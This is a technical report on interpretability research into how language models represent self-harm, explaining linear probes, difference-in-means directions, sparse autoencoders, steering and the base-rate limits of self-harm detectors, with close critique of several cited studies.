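# How language models represent self-harm internally: evidence from probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

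## What self-harm means inside a language model, and how it is measured

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The network computes long lists of numbers to make each prediction. Researchers who work with open models can record these lists, compare them across texts and change them while the model writes. A small part of this research concerns suicide and self-harm.

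This report is about whether a language model represents self-harm as a distinct category or only as another case of "harmful", and whether changing that representation changes what the model does. Finding a distinct category would not show that it affects behaviour, because a network can carry information that makes no difference to its reply.

### Mention, disclosure and request

"Self-harm text" covers at least three things. A mention is writing about the subject, such as "Our school is holding a self-harm awareness assembly on Thursday." In a disclosure, a person reveals their own risk, as in "I've started hurting myself again and I haven't told anyone." A request asks for help in doing the harm, as in "Tell me how to hurt myself." The three share much of their vocabulary but differ in who is at risk and what the writer wants. They can also overlap, since a sincere request is also a disclosure.

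OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation for a classifier that scores text and images for harmful content, divides the subject in a similar way. One category covers content that promotes or depicts self-harm. Another, "intent", covers statements by speakers that they are harming themselves or intend to, and "instructions" covers content that encourages self-harm or gives advice on it. These categories only loosely match mention, disclosure and request. The assembly notice depicts nothing and might not fit any category, and "instructions" covers text that gives advice, whereas a request only asks for it.

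A detector built for one kind of text may not work on another. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) trained classifiers on the activations of four small open models, using social media posts labelled as self-harm or not, and examined the mistakes. Most of the wrongly flagged posts were mental-health advocacy, posts that opened with a content warning, or descriptions of someone else's crisis. The classifiers misclassified these mentions as disclosures. The missed posts included news and legal items labelled as self-harm, so the labels seem to have mixed mentions with disclosures too.

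Classifiers for harmful requests in general have the same problem. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that they flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sounded harmful, on a prompt set independent of the training data. A detector trained on disclosures could make the opposite error and miss harmful requests, since a bluntly worded request may contain no expression of distress.

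According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a request that looks ordinary alone may have a very different meaning after earlier signs of distress. Experiments on isolated posts do not test this. *The Pain Axis* (2026) examines harm aimed at the model itself, which is distinct from self-harm by users. It describes a direction in the model's activations along which activation rises when users insult or demean the model. In 22 to 24 of 25 models, depending on the type of abuse, activation along this direction is lower when users turn the same words on themselves.

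### Activations and probes

A transformer, the architecture of all the models discussed here, is a stack of layers. Each token has a running activation vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from that vector and adds its own output to it:

x (after the layer) = x (before the layer) + output of the layer

Here, an activation is the vector x for one token at one layer. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros studied models ranging in size from Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers and 1,024 numbers in each vector, to Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers and 2,560 numbers in each vector. They used the vector at the last token of each post because these models process text from left to right, so only that vector can draw on the whole post.

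A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on such vectors. The usual form is logistic regression:

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The dot product w · x multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. The constant b shifts the total, and σ converts the total into p, the probability that the text belongs to the self-harm class. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for the self-harm texts and low for the comparison texts. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) uses the same formula to score whole sequences of an AI agent's actions as safe or unsafe.

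One of the two self-harm datasets had only 400 posts, while a probe on even the smallest model has 1,024 weights. With more weights than examples, a probe can fit chance patterns in the sample. L2 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, reduces this risk, and cross-validation checks for it. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros split the posts into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, in rotation. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random self-harm post above a random comparison post. Their best probes reached between 0.70 and 0.97, depending on the model and dataset.

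A high AUC means that a probe can recover the label from the activations, but it doesn't show whether later layers use that information. The probe may also be detecting something other than self-harm, since self-harm posts may differ from the comparison posts in sadness or in how often the writer uses "I".

### Directions

A cruder method needs no training. Average the activations of the self-harm texts to get m₊, average those of the comparison texts to get m₋, subtract, and scale the result to length one:

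r = (m₊ − m₋) / ‖m₊ − m₋‖

This is the difference-in-means direction. Any text then gets a score, its projection onto the direction: s = x · r.

Suppose each activation had only two numbers. If the self-harm texts average (4, 5) and the comparison texts average (1, 1), the difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r = (0.6, 0.8). A new text with activation (2, 3) scores 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.6. The self-harm average scores 6.4 and the comparison average 1.4, so the new text lies between them, slightly nearer the comparison average.

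The gap of 5 means little until one knows how widely the scores scatter. Cohen's d divides the gap by the spread within the groups:

d = (s̄₊ − s̄₋) / √((σ₊² + σ₋²) / 2)

Here s̄ is a group's mean score and σ is its standard deviation. If both standard deviations in the example were 2.5, d would be 2. Comparing models requires this standardization because the size of their activations varies widely. In Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros, the raw gap was 3.1 for one pairing of model and dataset and 6,767 for another.

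A probe and a difference-in-means direction can give different results, because a probe may combine weak signals from hundreds of dimensions, while the difference in means reflects only how far apart the two averages lie. Gemma-3-4B, for example, had a high AUC but the lowest Cohen's d of the four models.

To compare two directions, researchers use cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

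The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. If a harmfulness direction (one that separates harmful from harmless requests) were (1, 0) in the example above, its cosine similarity with the self-harm direction would be 0.6.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and mean differences require someone to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations, and the researcher inspects the entries afterwards. Its encoder computes how strongly each entry, or feature, is active:

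fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a feature is either silent or positive. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the feature directions dᵢ, plus a constant c:

x̂ = c + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

A larger λ leaves fewer features active on any one token. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The unexplained variance, up to 35%, could include a signal for self-harm.

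Before trusting a feature's label, the researchers checked whether the concept was reliably present in the text when the feature was active, and whether changing the feature changed the output in a matching way. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge passed both tests. It was active on references to the bridge, and when the researchers fixed it at ten times its highest recorded value, the model described itself as the bridge.

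Whether a concept gets its own feature depends partly on the size of the SAE's dictionary. One "San Francisco" feature in the smallest SAE split into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. An SAE may therefore lack a self-harm feature only because it is too small, and finding such a feature does not show that the model treats self-harm as a basic category.

Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied the same equations to classifiers trained to detect suicidal ideation in Reddit posts. They also measured how well the classifiers separated risk factors, such as financial crisis, from unrelated topics. For each risk factor, they calculated the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the average activation for posts on that topic and the average for unrelated posts. These results may not carry over to a general chatbot because the classifiers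 were trained only to detect suicidal ideation.

### Steering and ablation

Everything so far only measures. To find out whether a representation affects behaviour, a researcher has to change it. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, give the two standard operations. Steering adds a direction to the activation while the model writes:

x' = x + αr

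Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

x' = x − (x · r) r

Steering the earlier example text at (2, 3) with α = 5 moves it to (5, 7) and raises its score from 3.6 to 8.6, well past the self-harm average. Ablation subtracts 3.6 × (0.6, 0.8) from the original point and leaves (−0.16, 0.12), which scores zero. Fixing an SAE feature at a chosen value is also steering, because it adds or subtracts a multiple of that feature's direction.

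Values of α can't be compared across models. To make models refuse, Joad and colleagues used 100 for Gemma-2-9B, 15 for Qwen-7B and 2.5 for Llama-3-8B. Strong steering in any direction can also disturb a model, so a careful experiment includes random directions as a control. If a behaviour survives ablation of a direction, that direction may have been irrelevant, or the model may also carry the same information along another direction.

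### Three possible answers

A language model could represent self-harm in any of three ways, each of which leads to predictions. It could represent self-harm separately, with little overlap with other kinds of harm. It could represent self-harm only as general harm, so that a self-harm request looks much the same inside the model as a request for help with burglary. Or it could combine a component shared with other harms and a component specific to self-harm.

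| Answer | A harmfulness probe trained on other harms, tested on self-harm requests | Cosine similarity between self-harm and harmfulness directions | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | AUC near 0.5 | Near 0 | The self-harm direction changes replies about self-harm and little else |
| Folded in | As accurate as on other harms | Near 1 | Both directions have the same effect |
| Shared plus specific | Better than chance, but worse than on other harms | In between | The shared part affects replies to all harmful requests; the specific part affects only those about self-harm |

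The probe prediction concerns transfer from other harms because successfully distinguishing self-harm requests from burglary requests would show only that the activations carry the topic. A probe trained to do this would almost certainly succeed, just as a probe could distinguish requests about burglary from requests about baking.

To interpret the cosine similarity between two directions, we need to know what values to expect when they are unrelated and when they are the same. In a space of 2,560 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, so 0.3 is far above chance. Two estimates of the same direction from different samples will not quite reach 1, which is why Joad and colleagues built independent samples within a category where they had enough prompts. Both directions should also come from the same kind of text, such as requests. A self-harm direction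 computed from disclosures could differ from a harmfulness direction computed from requests simply because people phrase disclosures and requests differently.

Research on harm in general offers some support for two possibilities: that models represent self-harm as part of a general concept of harm, or that they combine a shared harm component with one specific to self-harm. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found the signal for harmful intent concentrated along one direction, which fits the first possibility. A feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet also fits it. The feature was active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse, and it contributed more than any other feature to the word "cannot" in the model's reply to a question about making an illegal drug. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and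 Refusal Separately* (2025) reports harmfulness directions that differ between risk categories, more so in newer models such as Qwen2 and Llama 3. This fits the second possibility, but the size of the specific components can't be determined from the directions without subtracting the shared component.

The closest worked-out example of the shared-plus-specific answer comes from research on refusals. Joad and colleagues computed refusal directions for eleven sets of prompts, none devoted to self-harm, and found typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. With an SAE, they found a small core of features common to the sets and many others that appeared in only one or a few. Yet steering along any of the eleven directions made the models refuse nearly everything, including harmless prompts, and the choice of direction mainly changed how the refusal was worded. This makes the steering column of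 the table somewhat less reliable, because two distinct directions can have the same effect on refusal rates. An experiment on self-harm therefore has to examine what the reply contains, such as whether it offers support, as well as whether the model refused.

Disclosures and harmful requests also call for different replies. In its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells them to refuse plainly when a user wants help with something illicit. If the request is about suicide, the model should withhold the information, respond warmly and point the user to help. A disclosure may contain nothing to refuse. The model should acknowledge the person's feelings, offer crisis resources where appropriate and never quit the conversation, and changing the subject counts as a violation. If a model did not distinguish disclosures from harmful requests, a developer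 who strengthened its response to harmfulness could make it turn away the people it should, above all, keep talking to.

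## Training a probe to detect self-harm

A model can't represent self-harm as a separate category unless its activations distinguish self-harm texts from other texts. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros tested this on four instruction-tuned models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters (Qwen3-0.6B, Llama 3.2-1B, Llama 3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B). They trained a linear probe at every layer of each model to tell self-harm posts from controls, and in every model the best probe did much better than chance. It is harder to establish what the probes were detecting, which depends heavily on the posts.

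### Posts and controls

The first of their two datasets, X-Sensitive, comes from *Sensitive Content Classification in Social Media* (Antypas, Sen and colleagues, 2024). It consists of 8,000 English-language posts on X, labelled for conflictual language, profanity, sexually explicit material, drugs, self-harm and spam. The self-harm label covers posts "depicting, promoting or glorifying violence or harm against oneself", including eating disorders. A post only has to depict self-harm to qualify, so the label includes mentions as well as disclosures. About 3% of the posts, or roughly 240, have this label.

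Antypas and colleagues found the posts by keyword search. For self-harm, they started with phrases typical of Reddit posts in earlier research on eating disorders and suicidal ideation, automatically added words with similar meanings, and checked the list by hand. Many posts that matched a keyword were harmless, and the words most typical of the non-sensitive half of the dataset include "depression", "mental" and "triggering". This is useful for training a probe because some of the controls share vocabulary with the self-harm posts.

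The labels themselves are shaky. At least three people judged each post, answering yes, no or not sure for each category, and a post received a label if at least one of them answered yes and nobody answered no. One yes and two "not sure" answers were enough. Agreement across all the categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.49. Wrong labels put a ceiling on the AUC that any probe can reach. If a share e of the labels in each half of a balanced dataset is wrong at random, a probe whose true AUC is A will appear to score:

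0.5 + (1 − 2e)(A − 0.5)

If 15% of the labels were wrong, a perfect probe would score 0.85. Nobody knows the label error rate for X-Sensitive, so a middling AUC on it could be due to the model or to mislabeled examples.

Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros took 200 self-harm posts from this dataset and 200 controls with none of the six labels. They also took 600 posts from SH-Detection, which Sivasothy Tharsi put online in 2025. Half of these were labelled as self-harm, and the rest were controls that could come from any other category. One control reads "done with the stress".

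The X-Sensitive controls are not sensitive posts, so a probe that detected sensitive content of any kind could reach the same AUC. Some of the 200 self-harm posts probably also contain swearing or insults, since the average sensitive post in the dataset has 1.4 labels. X-Sensitive already includes posts about drugs and posts with conflictual language, and using either as controls would have been an easy way to test whether the probe responds to self-harm specifically. SH-Detection is better for this purpose if its other categories include distressing or offensive material. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) goes further in comparing kinds of harm, using a separate probe for each subcategory.

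Trivial differences between the groups can also reveal the label. In AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, every request ends with a full stop, while the harmless instructions in a set called Alpaca usually don't. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* reports that a classifier given only the final punctuation separates the two almost perfectly, so the study strips it. The problem is worse for a probe on the last token, which may be the punctuation mark itself. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros removed web addresses, collapsed extra spaces, anonymised usernames and dropped posts under 20 characters, but none of these steps removes final punctuation. In X-Sensitive as a whole, self-harm posts and non-sensitive posts have similar average lengths (166 characters against 176) and numbers of emoji (0.44 against 0.32), so length and emoji count, at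 least, are weak cues.

### Token, layer and penalty

After collecting the posts, a researcher must choose which activation to give the probe. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros used the last token's activation. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* uses the average over the last eight tokens, and *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* mostly uses the highest value of each number in the activation vector across all the prompt's tokens.

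This choice changes the resulting direction. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* compares two harmful-intent directions in four instruction-tuned models, one based on highest values and the other on the last token. The two were about 73° apart in the same layer (cosine similarity 0.29), but each had an AUC between 0.91 and 0.99 on activations extracted the other way. A model may therefore have a different self-harm direction for each way of reading its activations, rather than a single one.

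Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros trained probes at every layer and reported the one with the highest average AUC over the five test folds. Their reported figure is probably a little too high, because they used the same folds to choose the layer and to score it, and with 28 or 34 layers to choose from, some will score well by chance. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* avoids this by choosing the layer on the training portion alone. With only a few hundred prompts, its choice still varied widely depending on which prompts were held out, from layer 12 to 23 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 27 to 45 in Qwen2.5-14B.

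The L2 penalty needs more care than its usual one-line mention suggests. In the standard software, training minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b)))

where yᵢ is +1 for a self-harm post and −1 for a control. A smaller C means a stronger penalty on large weights. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros set C to 1 everywhere and fed in the activations without rescaling them. Suppose that activations at one layer are ten times larger than at another. Weights a tenth of the size then give the same scores, and the penalty term shrinks a hundredfold. A fixed C is therefore strict where activations are small and lax where they are large. Activations differ greatly in size between these models, and in most transformers the residual stream grows with depth, so comparing probes across models or layers partly means comparing penalties. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation first, as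 *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* does, removes most of the problem.

A strong enough penalty also makes a probe's direction almost identical to the difference in means. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) shows this in a study of detectors for harmful requests. With only 100 examples per class, every value of C gave a cross-validated AUC of about 1, so the tie was broken by choosing the smallest C, which is the strongest penalty. The resulting probe had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 to the difference in means. With 2,000 examples and a weaker penalty, the cosine similarity fell to 0.32 at one token position and 0.21 at another. At the first position, the probe reached an AUC of 0.806, compared with 0.741 for the difference in means.

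### The scores and the mistakes

Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros obtained these results at the best layer for each model, with the standard deviation of the AUC across the five folds:

| Model | X-Sensitive: AUC | X-Sensitive: d | SH-Detection: AUC | SH-Detection: d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.703 ± 0.016 | 0.95 | 0.923 ± 0.017 | 2.03 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.808 ± 0.040 | 1.26 | 0.952 ± 0.011 | 2.06 |
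| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.804 ± 0.040 | 1.14 | 0.972 ± 0.011 | 2.08 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.817 ± 0.050 | 0.71 | 0.969 ± 0.012 | 1.18 |

On X-Sensitive the three larger models differ by 0.013, far less than the variation between folds and too little to rank them. Switching to SH-Detection raises the AUC by between 0.14 and 0.22. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros attribute this to the figurative language in X-Sensitive and the cleaner labels in SH-Detection, but easier controls could also raise the AUC. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* shows this effect for harmful requests, using the same four base-model probes and the same harmful prompts with two sets of controls. The AUCs were 0.67 to 0.84 when the controls were harmless prompts written to sound alarming, and 0.944 to 0.998 when they were ordinary instructions, such as a request for tips on staying healthy.

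The probe's mistakes on X-Sensitive are consistent with it relying a good deal on vocabulary. It wrongly flagged advocacy posts and content warnings, which use the words of a crisis even though the writer isn't in one. It also missed self-harm posts that used figurative language or alluded to popular culture. These misses are more worrying for anyone who wants to detect disclosures, since people don't always state their own risk outright. The analysis is qualitative, though, and gives no count of each kind of error.

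### Whether self-harm "crystallizes" late

Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros conclude that self-harm information "crystallizes" at 93% to 97% of the depth of the network. The variation within this range mostly reflects how many layers each model has. The best layer was the last one in six of the eight pairings of model and dataset, and the second-to-last in the other two. If layers are numbered from zero and a layer's depth is its number divided by the total number of layers, the last layer is at 94% in a 16-layer model, 96% in a 28-layer model and 97% in a 34-layer model. The second-to-last layer of a 28-layer model is at 93%.

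The AUC was highest at or next to the last layer, but the information may first appear earlier. A signal from an early layer can persist in the residual stream, and the AUC rises over many layers. Part of that rise could come from the fixed penalty, which constrains the probe less as activations grow. Another part could come from next-word prediction. The last layer's activation determines the next word, and the likely next words after a self-harm post differ from those after a post about a football match, so a probe there might be detecting the predicted continuation.

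For Llama 3.2-3B on SH-Detection, the effect size peaked much earlier than the probe's AUC. Cohen's d along the difference-in-means direction was highest at layer 14, halfway through the network, at 2.20. At layer 27, where the probe had its best AUC, d was 2.08. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros interpret this to mean that middle-layer directions are potent but not yet sufficient for accurate classification. A simpler reading is that the two groups are already well separated by the middle layers, and that later layers add detail that a probe can use but a difference in means can't. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, probes for harmful requests trained on rescaled activations also did best well before the final layer, typically at layer 18 of 28 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and layer 17 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. These results come from other models and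 texts, but they are a reason to repeat the self-harm experiment with rescaling before drawing conclusions about depth.

The self-harm direction also changes across layers. Its cosine similarity averaged 0.76 to 0.92 between neighbouring layers, but only 0.14 to 0.38 between the first and last thirds of the network. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros describe the latter as nearly orthogonal and conclude that a direction from an early layer doesn't transfer to late layers. The cosines don't establish this on their own, because they are still far above those of random directions. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* also found that two harmful-intent directions with a cosine of 0.29 could each be used in place of the other, although those came from the same layer. Applying the early self-harm direction to late activations and measuring the AUC would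 test transfer directly.

Another weakness of raw cosines is that a few coordinates of the residual stream take very large values and can dominate the result. In one model, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that the cosine between two versions of a safety direction ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were left out. Putting the coordinates on a common scale narrowed this range sharply. The high similarity between neighbouring layers may be partly due to the same few coordinates.

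### From effect size to AUC

Cohen's d and AUC are both measures of separation, and under simple assumptions one gives the other. Suppose that the scores of the self-harm posts and of the controls along some direction both follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, and that their means lie dσ apart. Pick one post at random from each group and subtract the control's score from the self-harm post's score. The difference is also normal, with mean dσ and standard deviation σ√2, because the variances add. The AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

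AUC = Φ(d / √2)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1) ≈ 0.84. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* inverts the same formula to convert its AUCs into distances.

For Llama 3.2-3B on SH-Detection, d = 2.08, which gives Φ(2.08/√2) = Φ(1.47) = 0.93. The probe reached 0.972, so it captured somewhat more than the difference in means did. For Gemma-3-4B, d = 1.18 gives Φ(0.83) = 0.80, while the probe reached 0.969. The probe also scored higher for Gemma-3-4B on X-Sensitive, with 0.817 compared with 0.69 from d.

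The effect size d is probably inflated, which affects how to interpret the gap. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros describe five-fold testing for the probes but no such split for the directions, so they seem to have computed d on the same posts that defined each direction. Two groups drawn from the same source will have slightly different averages by chance, and a direction based on that difference will make those posts look separated. If the noise is spread evenly over k dimensions and each group has n posts, the spurious effect size is roughly √(2k/n). With 200 posts per group, it is 0.45 for 20 dimensions and 1 for 100 dimensions, and 1 is as large as most of the values in the table for X-Sensitive. Activations usually have most of their variance in far fewer dimensions than their length suggests, so the true inflation is hard to estimate without the data.

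The results for Qwen3-0.6B on X-Sensitive suggest that d may be inflated. The d of 0.95 implies an AUC of 0.75, but the probe scored only 0.703 on held-out posts. A probe can learn the difference-in-means direction, so it should seldom do worse than that direction. Either the probe overfitted, d is too high, or both. Computing the direction on four folds and d on the fifth would avoid inflating d.

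Inflation of d can't explain the Gemma-3-4B result, because correcting for it would lower d and widen the gap. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros infer that the model's self-harm signal is spread over many dimensions, which is possible but doesn't follow from these results. A linear probe uses a single direction, w, and an AUC of 0.969 along w corresponds to an effect size of about 2.6. So a single direction in Gemma-3-4B does separate the posts very well, but it isn't the difference in means.

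This can happen without any spreading. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. The groups' means differ by 10 on the first number, with a standard deviation of 20 within each group, and by 1 on the second, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The difference in means points almost entirely along the first number, because 10 is much larger than 1, so its effect size is only about 0.5, for an AUC of 0.64. The second number alone has an effect size of 2.5 and an AUC of 0.96. A few large, noisy coordinates could be dominating the mean difference in Gemma-3-4B in the same way, as its activations are very large compared with those of the other three models.

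Removing the direction that works and then training again can distinguish the two explanations. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* did this for harmful requests. After the difference-in-means direction was removed, the AUC of a newly fitted direction fell to 0.598 on average over four instruction-tuned models, and to near chance in the two Qwen models, so harmful intent was concentrated when read this way. If Gemma-3-4B's self-harm signal is spread out, a newly fitted direction should still have a high AUC after w is removed.

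This matters for the later work on steering, because steering usually adds or removes the difference in means. In the model with one of the best probes, that direction is a poor summary of what separates the posts.

### Whether word counts would do as well

An obvious baseline for a linear probe on a language model is the same classifier trained on word counts. If the two do equally well, the probe's accuracy shows only that words affect the model's activations. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros report no such baseline, and experience with harmful requests suggests that one could change how their results are interpreted.

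In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect harmful requests from the last-token, last-layer activations of models including Gemma 3 4B (most of the self-harm probes did best in a similar setting). Accuracy exceeded 98% on held-out prompts from the same sources as the training data. Simple classifiers that counted words and word sequences scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. The Gemma probes recognised only 8% to 34% of harmful requests from datasets not used in training.

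They then asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each request with something innocent, for example by changing "bomb" to "bread", and keep the rest of the sentence intact. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these rewrites as harmless. After paraphrasing that kept the innocent meaning, they classified 83% to 100% as harmless. The probes had been responding largely to the way people phrase a harmful request. They also misclassified 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words.

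The LessWrong post *harmfulness directions in olmo* tracks harmfulness directions through the training of OLMo, an open model with published intermediate versions, and finds AUCs of about 0.9 in the earliest versions. A barely trained network can hardly understand harm, but it does produce different activations for different words, which seems to be enough to distinguish harmful prompts from ordinary instructions.

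Probes compare more favorably with text-only classifiers in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, which uses texts that are hard to classify by matching words. Its test set, XSTest, has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. For example, the safe prompt "How can I kill a Python process?" has an unsafe counterpart about killing a person. The study always tested on types of prompt absent from training. The best text-only classifier, which counted short sequences of letters, reached an AUC of 0.728, while the probes reached 0.878 to 0.931, so the activations contained information that the letter counts didn't capture.

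The probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank on OR-Bench, an independent set. The text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840, so the margin for one model was only 0.03. The probes also flagged about a third of the benign prompts that sounded harmful, so they were partly detecting harmful-sounding language.

Thresholds transferred even less well than rankings. A threshold set to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, because those prompts received lower scores overall. This also somewhat weakens the result of Wang and colleagues, who measured accuracy at a fixed threshold. Accuracy can collapse when all the scores shift, even if harmful prompts still tend to score higher than harmless ones. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, which had stripped the punctuation,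 reports an average AUC of about 0.98 on an evaluation that includes three sources absent from training. Both findings can be true, because a direction may carry over to new texts even when the threshold has to be reset each time.

A fair test for self-harm is already possible with the dataset from Antypas and colleagues, in which 1,016 of the 2,000 test posts share none of the search keywords with the training posts. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros lost this separation by merging the training, validation and test portions before drawing their sample. Training a probe on the original training portion and testing it on those 1,016 posts would show how far it depends on the keywords, although only about 30 of these posts are likely to carry the self-harm label. Running the letter-sequence classifier on the same posts would show whether the activations add anything. A test for disclosures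 should also include pairs like those in XSTest, in which a person's own disclosure and a helpline volunteer's account of a shift use the same vocabulary.

### How many flags would be correct

Such a probe is usually applied to texts in which self-harm is rare, so AUC is a poor measure of its usefulness. AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag a third or half of all harmless messages. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) therefore computes the area on a logarithmic scale, between false-positive rates of 0.1% and 10%. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* reports the share of harmful requests caught when 1% of harmless ones are flagged. At that rate, two ways of fitting a direction caught 71% and 80% of harmful requests, although their average AUCs were almost the same, at 0.975 and 0.982.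 A publicly available safety classifier with 9 billion parameters caught only 30%, despite an AUC of 0.94.

The self-harm study doesn't report the share of self-harm posts caught at a fixed false-positive rate, but the normal approximation gives a rough estimate. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe on SH-Detection (AUC 0.972) would catch about 65% of the self-harm posts, and the best on X-Sensitive (AUC 0.817) would catch about 15%. The approximation can be far off, as it is for the 9-billion-parameter classifier, where it predicts 45%.

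Results from classifiers trained directly on X-Sensitive suggest that the posts contain more information about self-harm than the probes recovered. Antypas and colleagues fine-tuned three models on the dataset, and the better two had F1 scores of about 51% for self-harm. F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases found). If both were around 50%, a classifier would find half of the self-harm posts and wrongly flag 1.5% of the rest. At that false-positive rate, a probe with an AUC of 0.817 would find about a fifth of the self-harm posts. The comparison is loose because the fine-tuned models were trained on thousands more negative examples and were tested against different controls.

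*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) initially estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, though OpenAI warns that such figures may change materially. To see how this rarity affects a probe, suppose it finds 90% of these users and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Under the normal approximation, this requires an AUC of about 0.965, close to the best results on SH-Detection.

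Out of a million users, 1,500 belong to the group, and the probe finds 1,350 of them. It also flags 10% of the other 998,500, which is 99,850 people. The share of flags that are correct is

1,350 / (1,350 + 99,850) ≈ 1.3%

Only about one in 75 people the probe flags belongs to the group, and the probe still misses 150 people who do. On the balanced samples of Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros, 90% of the same probe's flags would be correct.

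Lowering the false-positive rate to 1% while still finding 90% of the users at risk would make 12% of flags correct, but none of the self-harm probes could do that on these assumptions. For half of its flags to be correct, a probe with an AUC of 0.972 needs a threshold so high that it finds only about a quarter of the users at risk. OpenAI acknowledges that its own detection system also has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the true cases.

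Whether a 1.3% hit rate is acceptable depends on what a flag does. 100,000 false flags may be acceptable if each prompts a slower, more careful check of the conversation, but may not be if each changes the model's reply. A probe that scores single messages would have an even lower hit rate. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent, and at that rate fewer than one in 200 of the same probe's flags would be correct. False flags also accumulate. At a 1% false-positive rate per message, a user who sends 20 harmless messages in a week has an 18% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent.

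## Finding self-harm features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder gives researchers thousands of directions that they can inspect one at a time, whereas a probe gives them a single direction, which they can interpret only from its scores and mistakes. If a model represents self-harm separately from sadness, swearing and violence, some of its features should be active on text about self-harm but not on text about the others. Several open models do have features with labels such as "suicidal thoughts". But other language models wrote most of these labels, and researchers can easily mistake a feature that responds to the word "suicide" for one that responds to people at risk.

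### Searching a dictionary

Each SAE is trained on activations from one place in one model, such as the residual stream or what a layer's MLP (the part that processes each token separately) adds to it. Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually start with published ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) includes SAEs for the chat versions of Gemma 3. A chat model is better suited than a base model to finding self-harm features, because models mostly receive disclosures and requests about self-harm in conversation.

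The next step is to run the model on texts that differ in subject and little else. Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in *Safe-SAIL*, looking for features about pornography, politics, violence and terror. For each text on one of these subjects, they had a language model write a version that drops the subject but otherwise stays as close as possible to the original. In one pair, which describes a shooting game, "Terrorist organizations" becomes "Enemy forces". Both versions keep the game's title, "Terror Attack", so the rewriting doesn't always remove the subject completely.

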